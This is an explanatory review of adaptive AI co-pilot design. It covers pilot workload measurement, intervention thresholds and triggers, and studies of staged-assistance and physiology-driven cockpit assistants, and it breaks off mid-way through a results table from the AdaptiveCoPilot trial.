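# When an AI co-pilot should intervene: adaptive help, pilot workload and distraction in the cockpit

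## Pilot workload, cockpit alerts and the ways an assistant can help

An AI co-pilot is software that monitors the state of the aircraft, the flight plan and, in some designs, the pilot, and helps somewhat as a second crew member would. Researchers have worked on such systems for military and civil cockpits since the 1980s. Much of the difficulty is deciding when to help, since an interruption at a busy moment takes attention the pilot needs for flying, but waiting too long makes the help useless.

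An approach to landing shows the problem. Airlines set limits on speed, height relative to the glide path, rate of descent, and flap and landing gear position for the last part of an approach. An approach within all of these limits is "stabilised". A crew still outside any of them at a set height, often 1,000 feet in cloud, should go around, which means climbing away and trying again. Suppose an airliner is at 900 feet and 30 knots above its reference landing speed. A controller is radioing the crew an instruction, and the pilot at the controls has not yet reacted to the speed.

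The assistant can stay silent, in case the pilot has seen the speed and is about to correct it. It can give a prompt, a cue that directs attention to something without saying what to do, such as "check speed". It can give advice, a recommended course that the pilot may accept or reject, in this case to go around. Or it can take an action, changing the thrust or the flight path itself. Prompts, advice and actions are all interventions, meaning anything the assistant does that reaches the pilot or the aircraft. The intervention threshold is the level of estimated need at which the assistant stops being silent or moves to a stronger form of help. A low threshold produces more false alerts, which are interventions when the pilot needed no help, while a high one makes some help come too late.

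The right choice depends partly on why the pilot has not reacted. According to Air Facts Journal's *Sharing Safety Guidance on Stabilized Approaches* (2026), most pilots know the criteria for a stabilised approach but far fewer consistently act on them. A prompt is enough for a pilot who has not noticed the speed, but it does much less for one who has seen it and is continuing anyway.

### What the second pilot does now

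Airline crews already address this problem by dividing the work between two pilots. Before each flight, the commander decides who will be the pilot flying, who controls the aircraft's path. The other is the pilot monitoring, who handles the radio, reads the checklists and cross-checks what the pilot flying does, according to SKYbrary's *Pilot Flying (PF) and Pilot Monitoring (PM)*.

The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Standard Operating Procedures and Pilot Monitoring Duties for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (2017) describes when the pilot monitoring should move from prompting the other pilot to taking control. If the aircraft drifts above the glide path, the pilot monitoring calls "1-dot high", a reading from the glide path instrument, and expects the answer "correcting". If the other pilot doesn't respond to two such challenges in a row and safety requires it, the pilot monitoring says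 "I have control, going around", takes over and breaks off the approach.

Pilots do not always monitor well. The FAA's *ACT ARC Reco 16 4*, a recommendation from an advisory committee on pilot training, cites a long list of accidents and incidents in which US investigators found inadequate monitoring, and singles out Colgan Air flight 3407, Air France flight 447 and Asiana flight 214. The Asiana crew let the speed decay on approach to San Francisco until the aircraft struck the sea wall short of the runway. They lacked a timely callout such as "check speed", and a pilot flying alone would have no colleague to make one.

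### Workload and how to measure it

Workload is the share of a pilot's limited mental capacity that the current tasks take up. *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control* points out that it can rise either because the tasks demand more or because the capacity shrinks, for instance through fatigue. A landing approach that is easy for one pilot can be nearly too much for another at the end of a long duty day.

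The most direct way to measure workload is to look at how well the pilot performs, for example how far the speed wanders from its target. But a good pilot can hold the speed perfectly and have no capacity left for anything else, so experimenters often add a secondary task, such as pressing a button when a light comes on, and time the responses. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Theory and Design of Adaptive Automation in Aviation Systems*, judged variations on the secondary-task method the most reliable measures available. They also noted that it was hard to find a measure that both caught momentary changes and fitted easily into a cockpit.

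Another way to measure workload is to ask people about it, usually with the NASA-TLX, a questionnaire they fill in after a task. NASA describes its score as a weighted average of ratings on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand, performance, effort and frustration. In the original procedure, people also look at each of the fifteen possible pairs of scales and pick the one that mattered more to the workload. Each scale's weight is the number of times it was picked, and the overall score is the sum of the weighted ratings divided by fifteen.

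Hart and Staveland, in *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, treated workload as the burden on a person of reaching a given level of performance, so they wanted the person's own account of it. They acknowledged that people mean different things by "workload" and remember only part of what a busy minute felt like, and that the scale has no natural zero or maximum. Raters disagree about absolute scores but agree fairly well on which of two tasks was harder. This makes the NASA-TLX useful for comparing two assistants after a simulator session, but it is of little use to an assistant that needs an estimate within a second.

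Bodily signals can provide a continuous estimate of workload. Candidates include heart rate variability, pupil size, electrical activity in the brain, and functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), which estimates brain activity from blood oxygen measured through the scalp. These signals are especially useful because they are available even when a pilot is thinking hard and not touching anything, but they are difficult to interpret. Parasuraman and colleagues observed that a reaction time of 200 milliseconds is plainly fast, whereas a brain response of 15 microvolts can't be interpreted without the details of the recording.

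### Why two voices clash

Total workload is only part of the story, because some pairs of tasks get in each other's way far more than others. The standard account is multiple resource theory. Its author, Wickens, in *Multiple Resources and Mental Workload*, divides mental work along four dimensions:

- the stage of the work (perceiving and thinking, or choosing and carrying out a response)
- its code (verbal or spatial)
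- the sense it uses (hearing or sight)
- within sight, the kind of vision (focal vision for reading and recognising things, ambient vision for orientation and movement)

The more resources two tasks share, the more they interfere with each other. Listening and looking use separate channels but still draw on common perceptual resources, so they can interfere too.

Wickens turns this into a score. Each task counts 0 if it is automatic, 1 if easy and 2 if difficult, and each dimension on which the two tasks overlap adds one point, so the total runs from 0 to 8. If the radio call and the prompt in the fast approach count as easy and flying by hand as difficult, a spoken "check speed" scores 5 against the radio call, because the pilot has to hear and understand both, but only 4 against the flying. A symbol on the flight display scores 3 against the radio call and 7 against the flying, because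 the pilot is already using focal vision on spatial information there. These figures only illustrate the rules, but they show that during a busy approach both spoken and visual prompts use a channel the pilot is already using.

A driving simulator study gives the model some support. The study varied the road and how a side task was presented to the driver, and the model accounted for 98% of the variance in how interference affected responses to hazards and 92% of the variance in how it affected the side task. The model predicted lane keeping poorly, partly because drivers protected that task at the expense of others. Pilots may well do the same, in which case a badly timed prompt would make them miss a radio instruction without visibly affecting their flying. Wickens also cautions that the model predicts which of two designs will interfere more, but cannot establish whether either is acceptable.

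### Ordinary alerts and modelling assistants

Airliners already carry many systems that interrupt the crew. A stall warning sounds, or shakes the control column, when the wing is close to losing lift. The collision avoidance system announces nearby traffic and, if the danger grows, commands a climb or descent. The *Mark V and Mark VII EGPWS Pilot's Guide* (2011) describes a common terrain warning system, which alerts the crew to ground or obstacles ahead, to straying too far from the glide path, and to being low without flaps or gear set for landing.

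SmartLanding, an add-on to that system, deals with the approach described above, using limits the airline chooses. The usual setting is 25 knots above reference speed, as AINonline's *SmartLanding software adds approach guidance EGPWS* (2009) reports. Beyond that, the crew hears "too fast, too fast". If the aircraft is still too fast below 450 feet, they hear "unstable, unstable", and the maker expects a go-around. Honeywell's *Six facts about our smart runway safety solutions* stresses that the crew hears and sees nothing in normal conditions.

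This design is good in many respects because pilots can quickly learn the rule and predict what it will do. But the rule depends only on the aircraft, so the alert goes off even if a controller is talking or the pilot has already seen the speed. Some aircraft hold back minor alerts during takeoff, though that timing depends on the phase of flight, not on the pilot. Fixed rules can also cause false alarms. Parasuraman and colleagues recalled that early ground proximity warnings produced many of them, and warned that pilots who doubt a system may not use it effectively.

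Newer assistants add a model of the tasks, the crew's goals or the pilot. *Digital Assistant in Aviation* (Causse, Imbert and colleagues, 2025) contrasts them with conventional automation, which runs set functions by fixed logic with little regard to context. CASSY, a research system from the 1990s, inferred what the pilot intended and looked for mismatches between the pilot's actions and the demands of the situation. Systems like this, which model the crew's tasks and goals and behave like an additional crew member, are called associate systems.

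Other designs in the same review cover the whole range of interventions:

| System | What it monitors | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| FETA | Where the pilot looks, compared with recordings of sixteen airline pilots | Plays a prompt such as "check speed" when the pilot has neglected an instrument |
| HARVIS | Speed, glide path and aircraft configuration, against tolerances drawn from expert pilots | Advises a go-around |
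| COGPIT | The pilot's mental state and the mission | Alerts, suggests a correction or temporarily takes control, depending on how impaired the pilot is |

FETA could catch a lapse of attention before the speed drifts, which SmartLanding cannot do. However, its spoken alerts could interfere with air traffic control calls, which Causse and colleagues list among its limitations.

*Enabling Civil Single-Pilot Operations* (Puca and Guglieri, 2024) divides the field by what the assistant tracks. In the older, military line of work, the assistant looks for departures from an expected sequence of tasks. In a growing body of newer work, it tries to infer the pilot's mental state from bodily signals. An assistant that tracks tasks can be wrong about what the pilot should be doing, for instance when the pilot has a good reason to depart from the expected sequence, and one that relies on bodily signals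 can misjudge the pilot's mental state.

### What can set off adaptive help

Parasuraman and colleagues wrote about fighter aircraft, but their 1992 list of triggers still organises the subject. It has four entries.

The simplest trigger is a critical event. For example, when a pilot begins a "pop-up" attack, a sudden climb from low level to release a weapon, the system automates all the aircraft's defensive measures. Crews can understand such rules and set them before the mission. The weakness is that the help starts whether or not the pilot is overloaded.

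An assistant could use the pilot's measured workload to decide when to help. For example, it could time the pilot's responses to a secondary task and take over a minor job when those responses slow down. But a single figure for workload can mislead, because a pilot overloaded with visual information may still cope well with spoken information. The measure therefore has to show which kind of capacity is running out.

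A pilot's bodily signals can also trigger a change in the level of help. The system would store a profile for each pilot that links, for example, a heart rhythm pattern to high workload or reduced vigilance, and would respond when the live signal matched that pattern. According to a 1992 paper, the technology was a long way from ready for flight because of noisy cockpits, cost and pilots' mistrust.

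The last trigger is a performance model, which predicts trouble from what the pilot has to do. One such model uses queueing theory, treating the pilot as a single server and the tasks as customers waiting in line. When Walden and Rouse tested it in a simulated flight in 1978, people took longer over each side task when they also had to fly, regardless of how hard the flying was. An assistant with a good enough model could detect a growing queue and take over one of the tasks. A bad model would trigger help at the wrong times, and an enemy who behaves unexpectedly can make any model inaccurate.

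Designers can also combine triggers. HARVIS, for example, directs the pilot's gaze to an instrument only if the pilot has neglected it and the reading is abnormal. *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control* cites a later version of the list with five strategies, including a separate one for the operator's performance. Parasuraman and colleagues said that nobody had yet reliably demonstrated in a laboratory, a simulator or a cockpit that adaptive help works.

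### Who changes the help, and what the pilot loses

All these triggers belong to adaptive help, where the system itself decides to change the amount or form of its help. In adaptable help the pilot makes the change, for instance by asking for only spoken warnings until landing. *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation* also describes systems in which the person and the computer share this authority, each suggesting changes for the other to approve. Adaptable help keeps the pilot in charge but gives a busy person one more thing to decide. With adaptive help the pilot doesn't have to make that decision, but may not expect the changes.

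The main objection to having an assistant do as much as it can is the out-of-the-loop problem. A pilot who has left a task to automation loses track of the situation, and then has to take over at the worst time. Parasuraman and colleagues quote an estimate by McDaniel (1988) that a pilot watching an automated function can step in within about one second of a failure, while a pilot attending to something else needs several seconds. Some failures in a fighter do not allow that much time, so the pilot has to keep watching and the automation frees no attention.

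Early experiments mostly support the worry that automation makes people worse at noticing problems. Wickens and Kessel (1981) changed the behaviour of a tracking task without warning, and people who were only watching noticed the change more slowly than people who were steering. With automatic altitude hold in a helicopter simulation, pilots had low workload and performed better, but they reacted significantly more slowly to unexpected events in the hover. In a sorting task, however, people detected errors better under automation, although they were watching a replay of their own earlier decisions and may have recognised the hard cases. Automation seems to slow people's reactions in steering and tracking, which are much of what a pilot does on approach, but its effect on other work is less certain.

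### Four views of when to intervene

There are four main views of how an assistant should choose its moment.

- It should hold back by default and move from prompt to advice to action only as the need grows, much as a good pilot monitoring does.
- It should adapt its help to the pilot's measured mental state, because the same alert can be useful to one pilot and too much for another.
- The pilot should set the terms of help, since the person responsible for the flight needs to know what the assistant will do.
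- It should leave the pilot alone until the aircraft is close to a safety limit, and then act.

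## The case for holding back and escalating in steps

Reiner Onken, Axel Schulte and colleagues at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich, which is run by the German armed forces, have most fully developed the view that an assistant should hold back and escalate only as the need grows. The university's *Operator/Pilot Assistance* compares such an assistant to a digital crew member that holds back while the mission is going well and intervenes more strongly as a problem becomes more urgent.

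The work goes back to CASSY in the 1990s. When CASSY found a mismatch between the pilot's actions and the situation, it could alert the pilot, propose a correction or start a dialogue, but the pilot made the final decision. Strohal and Onken presented its successor, the Crew Assistant for Military Aircraft (CAMA), in 1997, according to *FOCUS*, a paper on an assistant for startled pilots. CAMA used one model of the situation to coordinate separate software agents for navigation, communication and threats. Causse and colleagues list mission deviations, tactical threats and workload peaks as its triggers, and report that it improved mission effectiveness and safety in simulation studies.

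### Three rules for a restrained assistant

Brand and Schulte (2021), in *Workload-adaptive and task-specific support for cockpit crews*, describe a helicopter assistant that follows rules Onken and Schulte set out in 2010. The basic rule is to let the crew work for as long as possible without intervening. There are three exceptions:

1. If the pilot is not attending to the most important task, the assistant guides the pilot's attention to it.
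2. If the pilot is still overloaded, the assistant changes the situation into one the pilot can handle.
3. If the pilot is unable to do the task at all and a failure would cost too much, the assistant takes over the task as a last resort.

The argument for these rules starts from a weakness of ordinary automation. A pilot hands the autopilot a task, such as holding an altitude, and then has to watch and correct it. Only the pilot is working toward the purpose of the whole flight. The autopilot will hold whatever altitude is set and can't detect that it is wrong for the flight, but an assistant with a model of the mission can.

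An assistant that can do most of the crew's tasks could easily do too many of them. The pilot may then lose track of what the aircraft is doing (being "out of the loop"), stop checking the automation (complacency) or follow it when it is wrong (automation bias). Automation can also create work when the crew is busiest, which Wiener called "clumsy automation" in 1988. Onken and Schulte propose giving the least help that suffices, so that the assistant catches the errors and the pilot still does most of the flying and deciding.

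A prompt leaves all the work to the pilot, so it only helps if the pilot has capacity to spare. Otherwise, the least help that suffices is something more than a prompt. Under the FAA's two-challenge procedure, a human pilot monitoring finds out whether a prompt is enough by trying one. The Munich assistant instead tries to calculate in advance which form of help will be enough. This helps when there is no time for two challenges, but it requires a usable estimate of how busy the pilot is.

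### Calculating workload from tasks

Brand and Schulte built their system for a two-seat military transport helicopter whose crew also directs several reconnaissance drones. The commander plans the mission and guides the drones, so the pilot flying has to do more of the work of running the helicopter. In a fast-moving mission, both can have more to do than they can manage.

The system relies on a task model, a hierarchy of everything the crew may have to do. The model divides large tasks, such as entering the mission area, into smaller ones, down to elementary tasks. It also records how long tasks take, how they depend on each other, how much mental capacity they demand, and which the automation could do partly or fully.

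The system must then determine what the crew should be doing and what it is doing. The tasks the crew should be doing come from a plan, a sequence of tasks that would achieve the mission's objective, which the system updates as the mission changes. The system infers each pilot's current tasks from button presses, control movements, speech and where the pilot is looking, because it can't observe thinking directly.

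Each task in the model has a demand vector, a set of eight numbers for the demand it places on eight mental resources:

- seeing: visual-spatial and visual-verbal
- hearing: auditory-spatial and auditory-verbal
- thinking: cognitive-spatial and cognitive-verbal
- responding: manual and vocal

For instance, finding a position on a map would score high on visual-spatial demand, while answering a radio call would mostly use auditory-verbal and vocal resources.

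When a pilot does several tasks at once, the system combines their vectors using Wickens's conflict matrix, a table with a row and a column for each resource. Each cell holds a number for how much a demand on one resource interferes with a demand on the other. The matrix is a finer version of the overlap points in the score described earlier. For a pilot flying by hand, a map search and an equally difficult radio call add the same basic demand, but the map search adds a larger conflict penalty because flying also needs visual-spatial capacity.

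The same calculation can predict workload. The system lays out the coming elementary tasks on a timeline, using their durations and constraints, and estimates the total demand at each point. It marks a workload peak wherever the total exceeds a threshold. In one of Brand and Schulte's examples, tasks for entering the mission area overlap with mission planning, and the estimate exceeds the threshold for a while. The assistant can therefore relieve the crew before the peak, which is hard to do if it only measures how the pilot is coping now.

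### From a trigger to an intervention

Three things trigger help: a predicted workload peak, a neglected task (one the plan calls for but the crew has not done in time), and a critical event, such as a system failure or a threat to a drone. The system cannot predict critical events, so it can respond only after they happen.

The trigger alone doesn't determine the form of help. The system traces it to the task that lies behind it and then works through three questions:

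1. **Is the crew already working on the problem?** If so, there is no need to point it out.
2. **If not, could the crew deal with it on top of everything else?** The system adds the demands of the missing task to those of the current ones and recalculates the workload. If the result is manageable, it gives a prompt. If not, it simplifies the situation.
3. **Is the risk high or extreme?** Only then, and only if the crew cannot handle the problem, may the system take over the task.

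The system prompts the pilot with a box on the cockpit display and highlights the objects the prompt refers to. To simplify the situation, it can propose a solution and add a shortcut button to the box, so the pilot can carry out the solution with one press. The control stick has the same button, so the pilot can press it without letting go of the stick. The proposal is advice, because the pilot can ignore the button. The system can also raise the level of automation, for example by having the mission planner propose tasks without being asked. When the system takes over a task completely, a synthetic voice announces the task, as a human colleague would, and the display adds it to a list.

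On the fast approach described earlier, a system like this, unlike SmartLanding, could stay silent if the pilot was already reducing thrust. If the pilot had done nothing, the system would estimate whether the pilot could deal with the speed while listening to a controller. If so, it would prompt the pilot. Otherwise, it would have to offer help that takes the pilot less effort than working out the correction unaided.

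### A missed checklist after takeoff

In one simulated mission, the helicopter was taking off from a landing zone with enemy troops approaching from the south. The planned route led southwest, then turned sharply north. The helicopter was so heavy that the pilot had to exceed its maximum continuous power limit to get off the ground.

The pilot should have gone through the after-takeoff checklist immediately, because completing it also switches on the helicopter's electronic warfare system. Two of the three parts of the configuration task had not been done. The third, turning off the landing lights, was unnecessary because the pilot had not used them in the threatened area.

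The system detected that the pilot was flying the takeoff while locating the helicopter on the map, and was therefore not working on the checklist. Both tasks relied heavily on visual-spatial perception and spatial thinking, so the workload estimate was already at a peak and the pilot had no capacity for another task. The risk was also high because enemy troops were close by and the electronic warfare system was still off. The system was therefore allowed to use its strongest form of help.

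The system next searched the plan for a task it could automate further. Configuring the helicopter for transit had three levels of automation, and the plan set it to manual. The system chose the fully automatic level and took over the task. On seven-point scales, the pilot gave the intervention a 6 each for support, timing, reasonableness and fit with the situation, and a 5 for the clarity of its strategy.

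A prompt would probably have been worse here, because it would have put a box of text in front of a pilot who was already short of visual capacity. This is the advantage of calculating which form of help to give instead of always starting with a prompt.

A second case involved the commander, who was busy with one drone's reconnaissance and forgot to assign a drone to scout the next leg of the route. The system predicted an imminent workload peak and raised the mission planner's level of automation, and the planner proposed the missing task. Because the task was urgent and critical, the system then accepted the proposal itself. The commander rated the intervention as very helpful, but the case shows that the commander can lose the chance to refuse when a problem is urgent, even though the design puts advice before takeover.

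### How the pilots rated the help

Brand and Schulte tested the system with trained military helicopter pilots, who flew realistic and deliberately complex missions in a simulator. They then examined 45 interventions in detail with the crews.

| Pilots' judgement | Share of interventions |
|---|---|
| The type of help suited the situation | 93% |
| The intervention was useful | 87% |
| The intervention caused no time pressure | 87% |
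| The pilot felt supported | 84% |
| The type of help was clearly understood | 78% |
| The timing was appropriate | 78% |
| The pilot had enough time to solve the problem | 67% |
| The system gave too little help | 14% |
| The system took away too much work | 11% |

These are good ratings for a research prototype. They correspond to about 42 suitable interventions and 35 clearly understood ones, so pilots approved of at least seven without clearly understanding what type of help they were getting. That may do no harm when the help works, but a pilot who is unsure whether the assistant has pointed out a task or taken it over may repeat the task or leave it undone. Brand and Schulte say future versions should be more transparent, for instance by announcing in advance which tasks the crew and the system will each do.

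Timing was also a problem in about ten of the 45 cases, where pilots did not rate it as appropriate even though the system had a plan, a workload forecast and an estimate of what each pilot was doing. Pilots complained of too much help about as often as too little. Raising the system's threshold for helping would probably reduce the cases of too much help but increase those of too little.

Brand and Schulte report that the system did avert the total loss of the helicopter several times, for example by extending the landing gear at the last moment or replanning the route shortly before an enemy could detect the helicopter. They argue that help without knowledge of the task could not have corrected such situations. This is more convincing for the route than for the landing gear, since common terrain warning systems already alert crews who are low without the gear down. The system also intervened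 on 37 types of task, which suggests that the task model covered much of the crew's job.

Brand and Schulte did not include a comparison condition, vary the system's configuration or test a hypothesis, so the ratings cannot show whether helping in steps works better than a fixed alert or an assistant that takes over sooner. The sample was small because experienced helicopter pilots are hard to get and need long training on the system. The 45 ratings came from a few people who each judged several interventions, which makes them weaker evidence than 45 independent ratings would be. Brand and Schulte acknowledge that tight experimental control was hardly possible because the missions were realistic.

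The pilots rated the moments when the system intervened, but not the much longer periods when it was silent, so these figures may not reveal times when it held back and a prompt would have helped. The study therefore supports the claim that this assistant usually chose a reasonable form of help once it had decided to intervene, but provides much less evidence on whether it was right to stay silent the rest of the time.

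### When the task model is wrong

The main objection to this approach is that the help is only as good as the task model. If the model lacks a task, the system can't detect that the pilot has neglected it. If the model sets a task's demand too low, the system may miss a workload peak and prompt a pilot who needs relief. The system can also mistake a sensible departure from the plan for a forgotten task.

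Künzel and Schulte (2023), of the Munich group, raise part of this objection themselves in *Concept of a Goal and Plan Recognition System for Adaptive Pilot Assistance*. They point out that assistants often depend on a pre-defined plan. When the situation changes unexpectedly, which is also when a crew is likely to need help, the plan can deteriorate until the assistant can no longer provide it.

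A different weakness of the demand vectors is that they take no account of fatigue, because they describe tasks and not people. Brand and Schulte's definition of workload includes the pilot's typical behaviour and departures from it, which could reveal some effects of fatigue. But a tired pilot who is still working in the usual way could have much less capacity left than the model implies.

The rules also work poorly for a pilot who can act but chooses not to. Suppose the pilot on the fast approach has noticed the speed and has capacity to spare, but continues anyway. Under the three questions, the system would give a prompt because the pilot could handle the problem. The last rule would not allow a takeover, because it applies to pilots who are unable to do the task. The FAA's two-challenge procedure does cover this case, because a pilot monitoring who gets no response can take control whatever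 the reason for the silence.

Brand and Schulte answer worries about the task model by arguing that an assistant needs to know why workload is high to do anything specific about it. The system uses demand vectors to identify the overloaded resource and an estimate of the pilot's current activity to identify the tasks responsible, so it can look for one to simplify. The University of the Bundeswehr Munich's *adaptive automation autonomy* similarly argues that automation has to know the coming demands as well as the current ones to offer help with particular tasks. In the checklist case, a racing heart might have shown that the pilot was under strain, but not that the electronic warfare system was off.

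This is a strong argument for having a task model, but a wrong model will produce help that is specific and mistaken, and a pilot under pressure may not have time to notice. The approach may be easier to apply to airline flying than to the military missions that Brand and Schulte used, because airline procedures already specify many of the tasks and their order. The system would still need to recognise when a crew has sensibly departed from those procedures.

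### Inferring intent, and helping a pilot who is alone

Künzel and Schulte's solution is to infer the pilot's goal from the pilot's actions, using an approach called "plan recognition as planning". Roughly, a planner works out how someone would pursue each possible goal, and the system checks which plan best fits what the pilot has done so far. The design uses partially observable Markov decision processes, a mathematical way of planning a sequence of actions when the state of the world is partly hidden and the results of actions are uncertain. If this works, the system would identify that a pilot diverting around a new threat is following a different plan, and the assistant could support that plan.

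The 2023 paper presented only a concept, and its functions had yet to be built. Künzel and Schulte then turned to tactical helicopter operations in *Plan and Goal Recognition System for Adaptive Pilot Assistance* (2024). University of the Bundeswehr Munich's *Schriften 2025* (2025) lists an evaluation of the system, as well as work on recognising when pilots switch tasks and on a language-model dialogue system for helicopter cockpits.

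Members of the group have also applied the staged approach to a much simpler aircraft. *MOREALIS* (Kuchar, Scholz and colleagues, 2024) describes an emergency assistant for a single-seat ultralight with an empty weight of up to 120 kilograms. Such an aircraft has no second pilot to notice a problem, and its pilots do not have to pass annual medical examinations. The design combines information about the aircraft with estimates of the pilot's medical and mental state. If these give cause for concern, the assistant first starts a dialogue with the pilot. If the dialogue doesn't produce a sufficient result, the assistant begins an automatic descent to a landing strip.

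The pilot has a limited time to reject the assistant's guidance and can overpower the automatic controls at any point. Each type of control surface has one part that the pilot moves mechanically and another that the automation moves with electric actuators. For some failures, the assistant skips the dialogue. A loss of engine power, for example, triggers the emergency descent almost immediately because a gliding aircraft has little time. Kuchar and colleagues also planned to add a model based on Wickens's theory so that the assistant could fit its suggestions to the pilot's remaining mental capacity.

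The project ended in May 2025 with a demonstration of a cockpit prototype, according to University of the Bundeswehr Munich's *MOREALIS closing event* (2025). Its design makes an exception for the most drastic action, firing the aircraft's rescue parachute. In a catastrophic failure, such as a loss of control, the system can prepare to fire the parachute, but the pilot has to agree. This protects the pilot from an unwanted deployment, which would probably destroy the aircraft, but it also means the system cannot fire the parachute for an unconscious pilot.

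## The case for adapting help to the pilot's measured mental state

Brand and Schulte's demand vectors do not account for a pilot's fatigue. Some researchers therefore want the assistant to also measure signals from the pilot's brain, heart, skin or eyes, and to adapt its help to them.

McKendrick, Feest and colleagues (2019), in *Theories and Methods for Labeling Cognitive Workload*, point out that conditions which overload one person may leave another with too little to do. Too little work is also a risk, because the pilot's attention wanders.

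On the fast approach described earlier, a spoken "check speed" could rouse a pilot whose attention has drifted after a long, quiet descent. But if the pilot is straining to follow an instruction from the controller, the same words could make them miss the rest of it. The aircraft's data would look the same in both cases, so the assistant would need some measurement of the pilot to tell them apart.

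### COGPIT and the disoriented pilot

COGPIT, the UK Ministry of Defence's "Cognitive Cockpit" project for single-seat fast jets, was an early design of this kind. *From Safety Net to Augmented Cognition* (Taylor, Brown and Dickson, 2002) traces it to an older idea for a "safety net" that would take over from a pilot who had blacked out under high acceleration or become disoriented. Pilots accepted the idea with some reservations, but overriding their authority "proved hard to sell".

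COGPIT had three parts:

- The Cognition Monitor estimated the pilot's state from brain, heart, skin and breathing signals, gaze, control movements, the pilot's own ratings and the flight situation.
- The Situation Assessment Support System tracked the aircraft, terrain and threats, and recommended what to do.
- The Tasking Interface Manager compared all this with the mission plan, then adjusted the automation of each task and the prominence of messages to the pilot.

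The pilot agreed to limits on these changes before the flight. Each task had one of six levels of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic. At one level in between, the system gave advice when asked, and at another it acted unless the pilot cancelled the action. For example, the system could release chaff, which confuses enemy radar, automatically by default but drop to a lower level when less than 30% of the chaff was left.

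Taylor and colleagues also worked out what the system would detect as a pilot became disoriented. When an aircraft accelerates with its nose down, the pilot's inner ear can register level flight. A pilot looking down at a map may not notice anything wrong and so feels no stress. Taylor and colleagues expected heart and brain signals to look normal in this case, which they considered the most dangerous kind of disorientation. The system would have to base its warning on the aircraft's attitude, speed and height. The body signals would become strong only when the pilot was struggling to recover or could not recover.

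Adapting help to the pilot's measured mental state has a serious limit, because a pilot who has overlooked a problem may be calm, and a system that waited for signs of strain would not intervene. Body signals are more useful once the aircraft data have revealed the problem, when they can help the system choose between a prompt such as "check attitude" and an automatic recovery.

The early trials offer only weak support. *Empathetic Avionics* (Adams, 2005) reports that the defence company QinetiQ put six pilots through six simulated missions in which automation increased as workload rose. The pilots' chances of survival seemed to improve, but QinetiQ's lead researcher said more trials were needed to confirm this. In early results from a US Navy laboratory, targeting increased by 200% when pilots had decision support. However, that experiment deployed the support at random, so the gain is not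 evidence that help works better when matched to the pilot's state.

### FOCUS and the startled pilot

A sudden bang or flash can startle pilots so badly that they briefly cannot think or act properly. Pilots can learn techniques for managing this, such as taking a breath before acting. But *Recovery from startle and surprise* describes a "startle paradox", in which these techniques are hardest to apply when they would help most. This is a good reason to let an assistant initiate help.

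FOCUS, an assistant for a pilot flying an airliner alone, helps in three ways. Green light around the screens and in the cockpit brightens and dims over ten seconds to guide slow breathing. A wristband vibrates once a second to imitate a calm heartbeat. The assistant also tracks the pilot's gaze and gives each instrument a score, which drops while the pilot is not looking at it. The score also depends on the instrument's importance and how quickly its reading is changing. When the score gets too low, a coloured box appears around the instrument, and a more urgent one follows if the pilot still does not look.

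*FOCUS* reports that five professional pilots tried the assistant in an Airbus A320 simulator. On final approach, a simulated lightning strike disconnected the aircraft's automatic systems. The pilots rated their startle at 7.0 out of 10 on average, so the scenario startled them as intended.

The pilots found the boxes useful, rating them 3.85 out of 5 on average. One had missed a change in speed and was glad of the cue. The calming functions helped less. Pilots said they had little capacity to spare for following the lights, and one did not try to breathe in time with them until the last breathing cycle, while nobody noticed the wristband. The startle paradox seems to apply to breathing lights too, since the pilot still has to notice them and do the breathing.

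Pilots also found the number of red boxes overwhelming and were unsure where to look first. More boxes appeared when pilots did not look at every instrument, and some stayed on because the eye tracker failed to register a glance. The assistant therefore added visual clutter for pilots who were already falling behind.

The trial did not test whether an assistant can recognise a startled pilot, because the developers had not yet built the automatic detector and the experimenters stood in for it. Two of them later worked on this problem in *Distinguishing Startle from Surprise Events Based on Physiological Signals* (Sharma, Duchevet and colleagues, 2025), which notes that startle and surprise can affect pilots differently but are often hard to tell apart in practice.

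### How AdaptiveCoPilot turns blood oxygen into a prompt

Wen, Middleton and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveCoPilot*, built and tested the complete loop, from a brain signal to a change in the help. It works in four steps:

1. **Measure.** An 18-channel fNIRS sensor shines two wavelengths of near-infrared light into the forehead and records ten times a second how much the tissue absorbs. From this, the software calculates changes in oxygenated and deoxygenated blood over the prefrontal cortex, which is involved in memory and attention.
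2. **Clean.** The software processes the signal in a sliding 10-second window. It corrects for head movement and filters out breathing and heartbeat.
3. **Classify.** Three separate classifiers label the pilot's working memory, attention and perception as "underload", "optimal" or "overload".
4. **Choose.** A language model, Microsoft's Phi-3, receives these labels along with the current task and where the pilot is looking. It then chooses the form of the prompt and how much detail to include.

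Wen and colleagues gave the language model 28 rules drawn from theories of workload and interviews with three experts. An overloaded pilot mostly sees a ghostly hand pointing at the right control, with only essential instructions. A pilot in the optimal state gets visual and spoken cues with some context. An underloaded pilot may get the hand, speech and text together, with extra details to hold their interest.

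The rule for overload may not apply to flying. When a pilot flies an approach by hand, their eyes are already busy, and by Wickens's scoring a visual prompt interferes with the flying more than a spoken one. A better rule would depend on which senses the pilot's current tasks use, which the three classifiers do not measure.

### The virtual Black Hawk trial

Eight licensed pilots, only one of whom was a Black Hawk pilot, worked through nine procedures from a UH-60 Black Hawk helicopter's preflight checklist in virtual reality. Each pilot did the task under three conditions, in varying order. In the baseline condition, they had a paper checklist and an alert when they made an error. In the random condition, they also got guidance in a randomly chosen form. In the adaptive condition, the language model chose the form of the guidance and adjusted its level of detail.

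In both guided conditions, a cue appeared 10 seconds after the last correct action if the pilot had not begun the next one. The system adapted how it prompted but not when, so an overloaded pilot waited as long for a cue as a bored one. The trial therefore provides little evidence about when an assistant should intervene, even though its design included a live estimate of the pilot's state.

One pilot still told the interviewers that "the system knew exactly when to give me the next step". If a fixed timer can leave that impression, interviews are a poor way to judge an assistant's timing.

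The table compares the adaptive condition with the other two. The first three rows give the published coefficients converted into odds, meaning the chance of an "optimal" label divided by the chance of any other label.

| Outcome with adaptive guidance | Compared with the checklist alone | Compared with random guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of "optimal" working memory | 2.0 times as high | 4.0 times as high |
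| Odds of "optimal" attention | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Odds of "optimal" perception | 4.1 times as high | About a third lower |
| Errors | About 55% more | No significant difference |
| Completion time | No significant difference (p = 0.30) | No significant difference (p = 0.40) |

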